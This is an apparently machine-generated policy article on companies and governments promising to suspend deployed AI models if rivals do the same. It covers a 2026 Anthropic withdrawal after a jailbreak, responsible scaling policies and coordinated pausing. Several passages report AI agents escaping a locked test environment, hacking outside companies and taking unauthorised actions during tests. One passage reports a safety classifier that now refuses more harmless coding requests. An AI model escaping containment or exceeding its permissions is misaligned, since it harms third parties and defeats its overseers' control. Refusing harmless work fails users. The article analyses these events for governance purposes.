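# Conditional and reciprocal commitments to suspend deployed AI systems

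## What suspending a running AI system involves, and what a conditional promise contains

A conditional commitment to suspend an AI system is a promise by a company or government to switch off a system already in use if named rivals switch off theirs. The suspension is reciprocal when each party stops because the others do, and only for as long as they do. The idea responds to the risk that an operator will keep running a system it believes is dangerous, for fear of losing customers, and perhaps a military advantage, to rivals that keep theirs running.

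More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories concede that competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Like most proposals in this field, the petition concerns the development of new models. Switching off a model that people already use hurts different people than slowing development does, and leaves different evidence for a rival to check.

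### What there is to switch off

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. A deployed system is a model that somebody is running on servers, which receive requests and send back answers. Most customers of the big American developers never receive the weights. They type into a chat page, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to use another), and the computing happens on machines that the developer owns or rents. Customers abroad therefore get "access to capability rather than possession of technology", in the words of Tech Policy Press. Suspension is possible because the service ends everywhere at once if the servers stop responding.

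Customers can reach the same weights by several routes, however. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells access directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a restart in which each of these platforms had to be reconnected separately. Customers also build models into their own products and can lose track of where. A law firm's guide for clients, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, recommends searching sales platforms, code-management tools and fallback settings for calls to a model that is no longer available. Some customers run private copies, which the developer may be unable to access. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot shut its models down once the Pentagon has deployed them.

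A company could cut off every paying customer while its own engineers kept using the system, perhaps to build the next model. Axios reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. A rival that had shut down its own system completely would be unlikely to accept continued internal use as a suspension.

### Suspension, training pause, delayed release and withdrawal

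In public debate, people tend to use the word "pause" for four kinds of stop without distinguishing them. The four differ in who bears the burden and in what an outsider can see.

| Kind of stop | What stops | Who bears the cost | What outsiders can see | How fast the operator can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | A model in use, for a time | Customers at once, and the operator in lost sales | The public service going dark, but little of what happens inside the company | Hours, if weights and servers stand ready |
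| Training pause | Work on new or better models | The developer, in lost time | Very little without inspection | Quickly, from the last saved state |
| Delayed release | The launch of a finished model | The developer, and customers who wait for something they never had | Whatever the developer announces or staff leak | As soon as it decides to launch |
| Permanent withdrawal | A model in use, for good | Customers, who must move elsewhere | The same as with a suspension | Slowly or never, since customers have left and the owner may have deleted the weights |

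OpenAI paused its own model training in 2026 after its agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Axios reported. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes a delayed release, in which OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of vetted entities. The nearest case to permanent withdrawal involves a single customer, the Pentagon, which gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks. Swapping one model for another on such a network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on the model takes much longer.

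Users who have spent two months learning a competitor's product may not come back, so a long suspension can become a withdrawal even if nobody intended it. A rival can check whether a public service is suspended by sending it a request and seeing if it answers, but no such test exists for a training pause. A joint suspension is therefore easier to verify than a joint training pause, at least for public services, but it burdens people who had no part in the agreement more.

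### The withdrawal of June 2026

One leading model was taken offline and later restored. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Two days later Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next. Officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. A formal letter arrived in the late afternoon, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

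The legal tool was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two grounds Commerce cited: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Both uses were new. The letter also treated remote access to software on a server as an export, although Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that it is not.

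The order formally covered only foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, as Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At least two of the about 200 organizations that had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, also kept access to it (Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos), according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its invitation to join the same program.

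Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and more than 100 US institutions got permission to use the model again, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warning of jailbreaks. One customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, but the order ended through negotiation.

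The government imposed this suspension, and no rival had to match it. In Anthropic's own tests, every other model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the one piece of exploit code at issue, yet those models kept running. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of capability that Mythos had set. The episode is good evidence that a company can take a model with hundreds of millions of users offline in an evening and bring it back in under three weeks, but it is not evidence about whether competitors would stop together. Anthropic's initial refusal is also not evidence that fear of rivals keeps dangerous models running, since the company said it thought the fault was minor. The suspension still hurt Anthropic, which later warned investors in its share prospectus that similar government action could recur, according to Business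 Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### The six parts of a conditional promise

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each serve a leading model. Both suspect that the same way of phrasing requests gets past the safeguards and yields working attack code, but neither wants to suspend its model alone. An agreement between them might read as follows.

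> This agreement is triggered when a tester appointed by both firms reports that the same technique draws working attack code from both firms' models. Each firm will stop serving its affected model, and every version that uses the same weights, to customers, through cloud resellers and to its own staff, except staff repairing the fault. Both firms will stop at noon on the day after the report, but neither must stay suspended if the other is still serving its affected model at 1 p.m. The tester will send hourly requests to both public services and may inspect both firms' server logs, and both firms will accept the tester's finding on whether a firm has stopped. The suspension lasts until the tester confirms that both repaired models block the technique, or for 30 days, whichever is shorter. If the tester finds that one firm has restarted early, the other may restart on six hours' notice.

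Most of the difficulty is in drafting the terms, such as the trigger. In June a former White House official said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic said that it surfaced a few minor, known flaws. If the trigger were only "a serious fault", Alder and Birch would face the same dispute just when they had to decide whether to suspend. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs and how easily others could find it. Such a score could serve as a trigger, though Anthropic's stated response to the worst class is to begin deploying mitigations at once, and it does not promise to switch anything off.

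The scope of the promise determines how much a suspension would disrupt the firm and its customers. Fable 5's users could fall back on an older Claude model the same evening, but a clause covering every model a firm runs would leave its customers with nothing from that firm. If the scope is too narrow, a firm can evade the promise by renaming a version and continuing to run it.

The matching condition names only one rival. If a third company, Cedar, sells a comparable model, Alder and Birch may both keep their promises and lose customers to Cedar. Adding Cedar to the condition solves this, but Cedar could refuse, and then nobody would stop. The promises set a fixed hour because if each firm waits for the other to stop first, both may keep running their systems. The hourly requests would detect a public restart almost at once, but use by Birch's own engineers would show up only in the logs,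 and only if the logs were accurate.

The 30-day limit is a less comfortable compromise. It prevents a firm that cannot repair its model from keeping the other firm's model suspended indefinitely, but it also lets both firms lawfully restart a model that still has the fault.

### "If the model can do X" and "if rivals stop"

AI companies already make a different kind of conditional promise. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment gives the standard form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. The primer's example is a model that can talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that could not keep determined users from getting such advice, or terrorists from getting the model's weights, should neither deploy the model nor store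 it. Read literally, this would also apply to a model already in service if the developer discovered the capability after release. In practice, the policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by the time of the primer focused on new models and set conditions for releasing them or developing them further.

A firm can check the condition in a promise of this kind by testing its own model. Under "if rivals stop, we stop", it must instead observe a competitor from outside, and the competitor may have reason to hide what it is doing. A firm whose capability test misses the danger keeps running the model without knowing the risk, while a firm whose rival declines to stop knowingly keeps running a dangerous model.

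Capability promises do mention rivals, but as grounds for releasing a firm from its commitment. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that early voluntary commitments contain "escape clauses", under which a developer may stop complying if someone who ignores the rules is close to building a more capable model. The firm must therefore take precautions unless a reckless rival releases it, whereas under a purely reciprocal promise it may keep running its system unless a rival's cooperation obliges it to stop. The agreement between Alder and Birch combines the two conditions, since a finding about the models triggers it and each firm's commitment then depends on the other's conduct.

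### Why anyone would believe it

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling treated a promise or threat as credible if its maker will still want to carry it out when the time comes. Sincerity on the day of signing is not enough. A party can change its own future choices in advance by giving up an option or attaching a penalty to using it. A general does this when he burns the bridge behind his army so that the enemy knows his troops cannot retreat.

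Alder and Birch may both sincerely prefer having both systems suspended to having both run a faulty model. But once Birch has suspended its system, its customers look for another supplier, and Alder would gain more by staying open than it ever could have while Birch was competing. The temptation to break the promise is therefore strongest exactly when the promise falls due. The agreement's threat to restart if the other side restarts is far easier to believe, because restarting brings the revenue back. Even so, the threat becomes less credible as the fault gets worse, since a firm convinced that its model could help someone attack a power grid may not want to restart it merely because a competitor has restarted its own.

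People hold four different views on suspending AI systems that may be dangerous. Some think a company should suspend its system only if its rivals suspend theirs, because stopping alone would give up its competitive position while rivals' systems continued to pose the danger. Others want the company that sees the danger to stop first and invite the rest to follow, because a promise that depends on everyone else stopping may never take effect. A third group thinks only governments can enforce a joint suspension, because companies cannot properly inspect one another or punish cheating. A fourth opposes reciprocal suspension altogether, expecting it to hurt users and reward anyone who cheats or does not join.

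## The case for stopping only if rivals stop

Supporters of this view think a careful developer can do harm by stopping alone. Its customers move to rivals, and the least careful of those rivals then determines how fast everyone moves. The careful developer also loses money and influence it might have used to make the rest of the industry safer. They conclude that it should promise to stop only when the others do. Anthropic comes closest to holding this position as company policy, which it adopted in place of a stricter one.

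### How stopping alone could raise the total risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the chance of a catastrophe depends on what all AI developers do, so one company cannot make the world safe by securing only its own models. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others train and deploy without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

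How far this applies to a model already in use depends on why the developer wants to stop. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented firms in the sample agreement, each receive 500,000 dangerous requests a month. Alder's safeguards block 99% of them and Birch's block 90%, so 5,000 get through at Alder and 50,000 at Birch. If Alder suspends its model and all of its dangerous users move to Birch, the total that get through rises from 55,000 to 100,000. Alder's suspension lowers the total only if fewer than one in ten of those users move.

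Suppose instead that a trick completely defeats Alder's safeguards but leaves Birch's untouched. With both models running, 550,000 dangerous requests get through. With Alder's switched off, at most 100,000 do, so Alder should stop whether or not Birch does. If the same trick defeats both firms' safeguards, Alder's suspension achieves nothing if all its dangerous users switch to Birch, and only a joint suspension helps. The argument for waiting is therefore good when both models share a fault or when the careful firm's model is the safer one, but poor when the firm has found a fault that only its own model has.

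Supporters also doubt that one company stopping alone would serve as a warning. A company may be unable to show that its model is safe or to persuade anyone else that it is dangerous. If it stops anyway, it may appear to be raising a false alarm, and a competitor a few months behind may treat the stop as an opportunity rather than a warning.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does want the industry to slow down and has proposed three steps towards that. Anthropic took only one of them on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI companies closely, concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus,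 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company will not do the rest of the pacing unless the whole industry does.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not make this conditional on rivals stopping, but he gives no test for how Anthropic would determine that safety was out of reach. He does not currently hold that belief, and his remark is about building AI and does not mention switching off models already in service.

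### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and dropped in 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and set required safeguards for each level. If the company became able to build more powerful models before it had the safeguards they required, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". This commitment covered pausing training and delaying releases, but not suspending models already deployed.

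A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), did commit the company to suspending deployed models. If Anthropic found that a model needed stronger safeguards than it had, it would first try interim protections. If those could not reduce the risk enough, it would "de-deploy" the model, replace it with a less capable one, and restore the original once the proper safeguards were ready. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to do this.

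Rivals' conduct could loosen these promises from the beginning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes how that exception grew. The 2023 text let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. From version 2 onwards, Anthropic could relax them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to publicly acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to regulate.

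In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropping both the pause commitment and the promise to take down a running model as a last resort. It kept the protections it already had and turned the more demanding safeguards for future models into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if competitors did not keep up. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

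Anthropic had two main reasons for dropping its promise to pause: competition, and the way the promise distorted its own judgment. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to do ruinously expensive security work or pause unilaterally, so everyone involved had a motive to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Williams and Freund take this concern seriously. They also note that Anthropic could have formally kept the promise and used the exception when the time came. They think this would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk it was adding, and they prefer a company that admits what it will not do.

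### The competitor clauses, one by one

The newest text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8. Its Appendix A contains three commitments that Anthropic calls "competitor-contingent".

| Clause | When it applies | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
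| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

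None of these is quite a promise to stop if rivals stop. The clause on competitors with strong safety measures comes closest, but it depends on whether rivals are safe. If every rival shut down its models, Anthropic would still have to decide whether those rivals could now argue that catastrophic risk was contained. Its duty would be to match their level of safety, which it could do by suspending its own models or by some other means.

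Appendix A names no companies and sets no limit by country. A competitor counts if it has a highly capable model or soon will, so a firm with a weaker model can ignore safety altogether without affecting Anthropic's duties. But one careless competitor at the frontier is enough to keep the clause on strong safety measures from applying, because the evidence must cover all such competitors. The clause on Anthropic's lead applies only if Anthropic is well ahead. If Anthropic is level with one reckless rival, the appendix therefore requires no delay, even though this is the race that supporters of the position fear. They would answer that the omission is deliberate, because they think delaying alone in that race makes matters worse.

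The clause on Anthropic's lead can also stop applying while the danger remains. If a rival catches up, Anthropic may resume before finishing its safety argument.

Anthropic judges the evidence itself. It admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies, and says it will then use its best judgment. The chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decisions on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' systems pose the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the risk report. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

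The wording hardly covers models already in service. Anthropic undertakes to "delay" development and deployment, but it cannot delay a deployment that has already happened. Elsewhere in the appendix, it says it would strongly consider "pausing" deployment in other cases, which might include a live service, but it does not commit to pausing. The rules on risk reports address running models most clearly. If Anthropic relies on rivals' conduct to justify a high level of risk, it must discuss the benefits, "if any", of keeping its existing models running.

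The definition of "highly capable" narrows the clauses further because it refers only to the automation of AI research. Discovering that a model in public use could help terrorists make a biological weapon would not, on its own, trigger either delay clause, and neither would a jailbreak like the one that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June.

### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled or is expected to, and AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains a large part of the doubling. Doubling means two ordinary years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, "effective scale", a combined measure of computing power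 and better algorithms, grows ninefold in a baseline year, so it would grow about 81-fold in a year at double the pace.

Anthropic relied on the expected doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company bases its finding on future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day before the filing, Anthropic had published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which said with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covers a single model, while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

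The finding matters for Appendix A because a model that crosses this threshold counts as highly capable. Anthropic may therefore have met half of the clause on its own lead, which covers a model it has or is about to develop. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and Anthropic has not claimed to have that evidence. Such a claim would be odd because, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. The clause on competitors' safety measures would require strong evidence that every frontier rival can contain catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not announced that finding either.

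There is no public sign that the November statement has triggered any competitor clause. According to Zinner, Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications and that further reports would follow. Meeting the threshold does trigger plans that Anthropic has adopted regardless of competitors, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' behaviour. None of these plans requires it to stop a running model.

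The episode partly supports Anthropic's complaint about the old policy. Once crossing a threshold no longer risked triggering a pause, the company declared one crossed based on a forecast. A sceptic could reply that the company found this easy to declare because so little depended on it, and both views may be right.

### What the other companies and their leaders have said

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also said in their safety frameworks that they might do less if rivals do less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a competitor released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and stay more protective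 than the competitor. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Neither framework committed the company to suspending a running model if competitors suspended theirs. OpenAI's clause was more demanding because it required the company to show its reasons before relaxing anything. Anthropic has gone a little further than either framework by promising to do more if rivals do more, but the conditions on that promise may never all be met at once.

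The chief executives have publicly expressed more willingness to pause than their companies' policies reflect. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He said he thought so. This is the purest form of the position, but it was an opinion about a hypothetical, and Hassabis did not offer to commit Google DeepMind to a pause. The question was also about developing AI, so it did not cover the models Google already serves to the public.

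Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, Axios reported. He also said that companies don't need to wait for an antitrust waiver before working together on safety, according to the Associated Press. Both statements were opinions, and a competitor could not hold OpenAI to either. OpenAI's most relevant act that year was to pause training, without waiting for rivals, after its agents escaped from a test environment. The argument for waiting is weakest when a company's own systems have failed, as OpenAI's had.

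### Who decides whether the condition has been met

The main objection to Anthropic's version of the position is that a promise doesn't bind a company that judges for itself whether the condition has been met. Anthropic decides whether it has a lead and whether its competitors are safe enough, and it can rewrite the policy if it dislikes the answer. Williams and Freund make a similar complaint about the whole policy, that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

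Much of the anger in February was about the earlier promise. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the policy made the conditions for a pause very clear, and that anyone who missed them had not read it. Mowshowitz collects that exchange and others like it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger responds that he had only said what the conditions were, and had never said they could not change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, saw the change as confirmation that the policy had always been empty.

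Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that people who break promises should face consequences. Mowshowitz largely agrees, but he objects that the old text read like a promise with an exception for emergencies, and that a company whose restraint depends on others should say so plainly from the start. Had Anthropic done so in 2023, rivals would have had a clearer reason to join, and nobody would have planned a career around a pause that was never likely to come. Mowshowitz expects that "somebody else is worse" will be used to excuse almost anything from now on. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long pause that seriously harms its own interests.

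Anthropic's Sam Bowman replied that the company had misjudged how much policy and coordination there would be by 2026. He said that the new version was an attempt to find the firm commitments that would have the most effect in a less promising environment, and that it offered more transparency that outsiders could verify. Habryka answered that a commitment is not firm if the company making it is still trying out different ones. In April Anthropic amended the text in response to readers, explaining on its policy page that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought that appropriate (Anthropic 2026). Few people had doubted this, and a rival still cannot tell from the policy whether Anthropic will stop.

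The critics are right about Appendix A, but outsiders can make self-judgment harder to abuse. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and independent reviewers can publish their disagreements. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did so after studying Anthropic's August report with access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the research threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures, when 2 would have been enough to cross the threshold. He adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

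That kind of review can catch a company judging its own models too leniently. But the competitor clauses depend on other companies' models, which a reviewer inside Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic could say that it lacked strong evidence of a rival's safety, and METR could not contradict it without similar access to the rival.

### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe a five-step scheme for frontier developers that deals with part of this problem.

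1. Developers, or outsiders acting for them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only once they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

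The matching condition here is very different from Anthropic's. A company that fails a test stops first, and its notice obliges the others to follow. Nobody has to prove that a competitor is safe. A developer that tests rigorously would find failures more often, but it would fall less far behind by reporting them because its competitors would stop too. Under Anthropic's clauses, a developer that finds a danger in a close race has no assurance that anyone else will stop.

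Alaga and Schuett offer four versions, which differ mainly in what makes a developer comply. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. The next is an agreement among developers to pause under stated conditions. In the third, the developers all hire the same auditor to test their models, and every developer pauses if any model fails. The strictest is a law requiring developers to run the tests and pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

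The shared auditor is the best answer to the complaint about self-judgment. An auditor with access to every company can compare them on the same tests, which neither Anthropic nor a reviewer confined to Anthropic can do. It would still rely on the companies to hand over their most capable models, including any they use only internally, and to stop when told. A legal duty to stop would address the second weakness. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but warn of practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

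The scheme restricts running systems less than its name suggests. The pause in the five steps applies to research and development, so a developer could comply while its existing models continued to serve customers. To turn the scheme into a reciprocal suspension, the parties would have to suspend live service as well and act much faster. Delay does little harm while a dangerous model is still in training, but once the public is using the model, people can exploit the fault while the auditor decides whom to notify.

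If coordinated pausing had been extended to live service and in force at the time of the June withdrawal, the finding about Fable 5 would have gone to the other developers, and a common auditor would have tested their models too. If those models had failed, as Anthropic's own tests suggested they would, several of the world's most widely used AI services might have shut down together over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor.

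## The case for stopping first and inviting rivals to follow

Under coordinated pausing, a developer that finds a danger stops first because it expects an agreement or a law to make the others follow. Supporters of stopping first and inviting rivals to follow think the developer should stop even without that assurance. They argue that no company will stop if each waits for the others.

Few people in the industry support stopping first without qualification. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close, having urged voluntary pauses until the industry settles on shared safety benchmarks (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that the company's August pause could be a guide to handling safety concerns (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). David Sacks, a former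 Trump official, argues that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, but he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do it without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their talk was probably a bid for rules that suit them (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). All three were talking about developing models, and none proposed switching off one that people already use.

### Responsibility and proof of intent

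The moral argument is that a company answers for the harm its own system does, even if a rival would have done the same harm. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who can take a job researching chemical weapons and knows that a keener man will get it if he refuses. Williams thought George could rightly refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. A developer that believes its model is dangerous is in George's position when it says its customers would only go elsewhere if it stopped.

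Someone who judges purely by results will not accept this argument when switching off a model would send its users to a worse one. But when only one company's model has the fault, both ways of reasoning lead to the same answer.

The other argument is that stopping first gives rivals evidence of a company's motives. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the AI industry, or even the safety advocates who come from inside it. A costly act can persuade people whom a statement would not. Suppose Alder gains $20 million in goodwill from looking careful. A press release costs almost nothing, so Alder would issue one whether or not it cared about safety. Switching off its model for three days costs $60 million in refunds and lost sales. If Alder cared only about its image, it would lose $40 million by doing that, so its rival Birch can infer that Alder has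 some other reason to stop. Birch can infer this only if it can verify that Alder has stopped and can roughly estimate the cost.

### Osgood's method

The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out how to make such a first move without inviting disaster. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to back out of the arms race when neither trusted the other enough to sign a treaty, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

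1. One side chooses a concession small enough that it stays safe if the other side takes advantage.
2. It announces the concession publicly, with a date, and invites the other side to respond in kind.
3. It carries out the concession on that date, whether or not the other side has promised anything, and in a way that the other side can check.
4. If the other side responds, it makes a larger concession. If the other side exploits the first one, it takes back just enough to restore its position.

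The side that moves first therefore does so unconditionally, but takes larger steps only if the other side responds. Osgood expected the other side to be suspicious, and advised making small concessions for a considerable time before concluding that it would not respond.

### Three attempts by governments

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for it to act. Mikhail Gorbachev answered on October 5 with similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. The United States completed its withdrawals by July 1992. These measures, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty. But they included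 no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised.

Both governments had their own reasons to act. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and neither side wanted small, portable warheads scattered across a collapsing Soviet Union. Many of the weapons had also lost their purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved.

Gorbachev had less success when he moved first. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and offered to continue the halt if the United States joined. He extended it several times. The Reagan administration kept testing, arguing that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and that it could not adequately verify a ban. It also pointed out that the Soviets had broken off the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. The Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, 1987, after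 almost 19 months in which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. One achievement of the halt was that in 1986 the Soviets let a private American group install seismic instruments near their main test site.

In the third case, many states followed, but the most important ones did not. On April 18, 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired from the ground at satellites. Such tests leave debris that endangers everyone's spacecraft. Within two years, nearly 40 states had made the same promise, including every member of the European Union. Only four countries had ever destroyed a satellite in such a test, and the other three (Russia, China and India) did not join. In December 2022, 155 states backed the idea in the UN General Assembly, while Russia and China voted against it and India abstained.

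In these cases, rivals followed when they already wanted to stop or had nothing to give up. A first move can help when both sides want to stop but neither dares to say so, because it shows them that they agree. The Soviet Union's unilateral pause in nuclear testing did not persuade the Reagan administration, which wanted to keep testing.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on August 18, when the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able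 to carry out the most serious kind of cyberattack. Forlini notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI's own safety framework had committed it to pausing development at that point. Work on products for customers continued throughout.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it kept to its safeguards. At the start of September, it disclosed that it had stopped some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. The company wanted time to install monitoring and secure its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A LessWrong commentary, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, described this pause as similar to OpenAI's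 but apparently smaller. The two pauses probably overlapped, but each company was reacting to its own failures, and Anthropic did not disclose its pause until most of the paused training had resumed.

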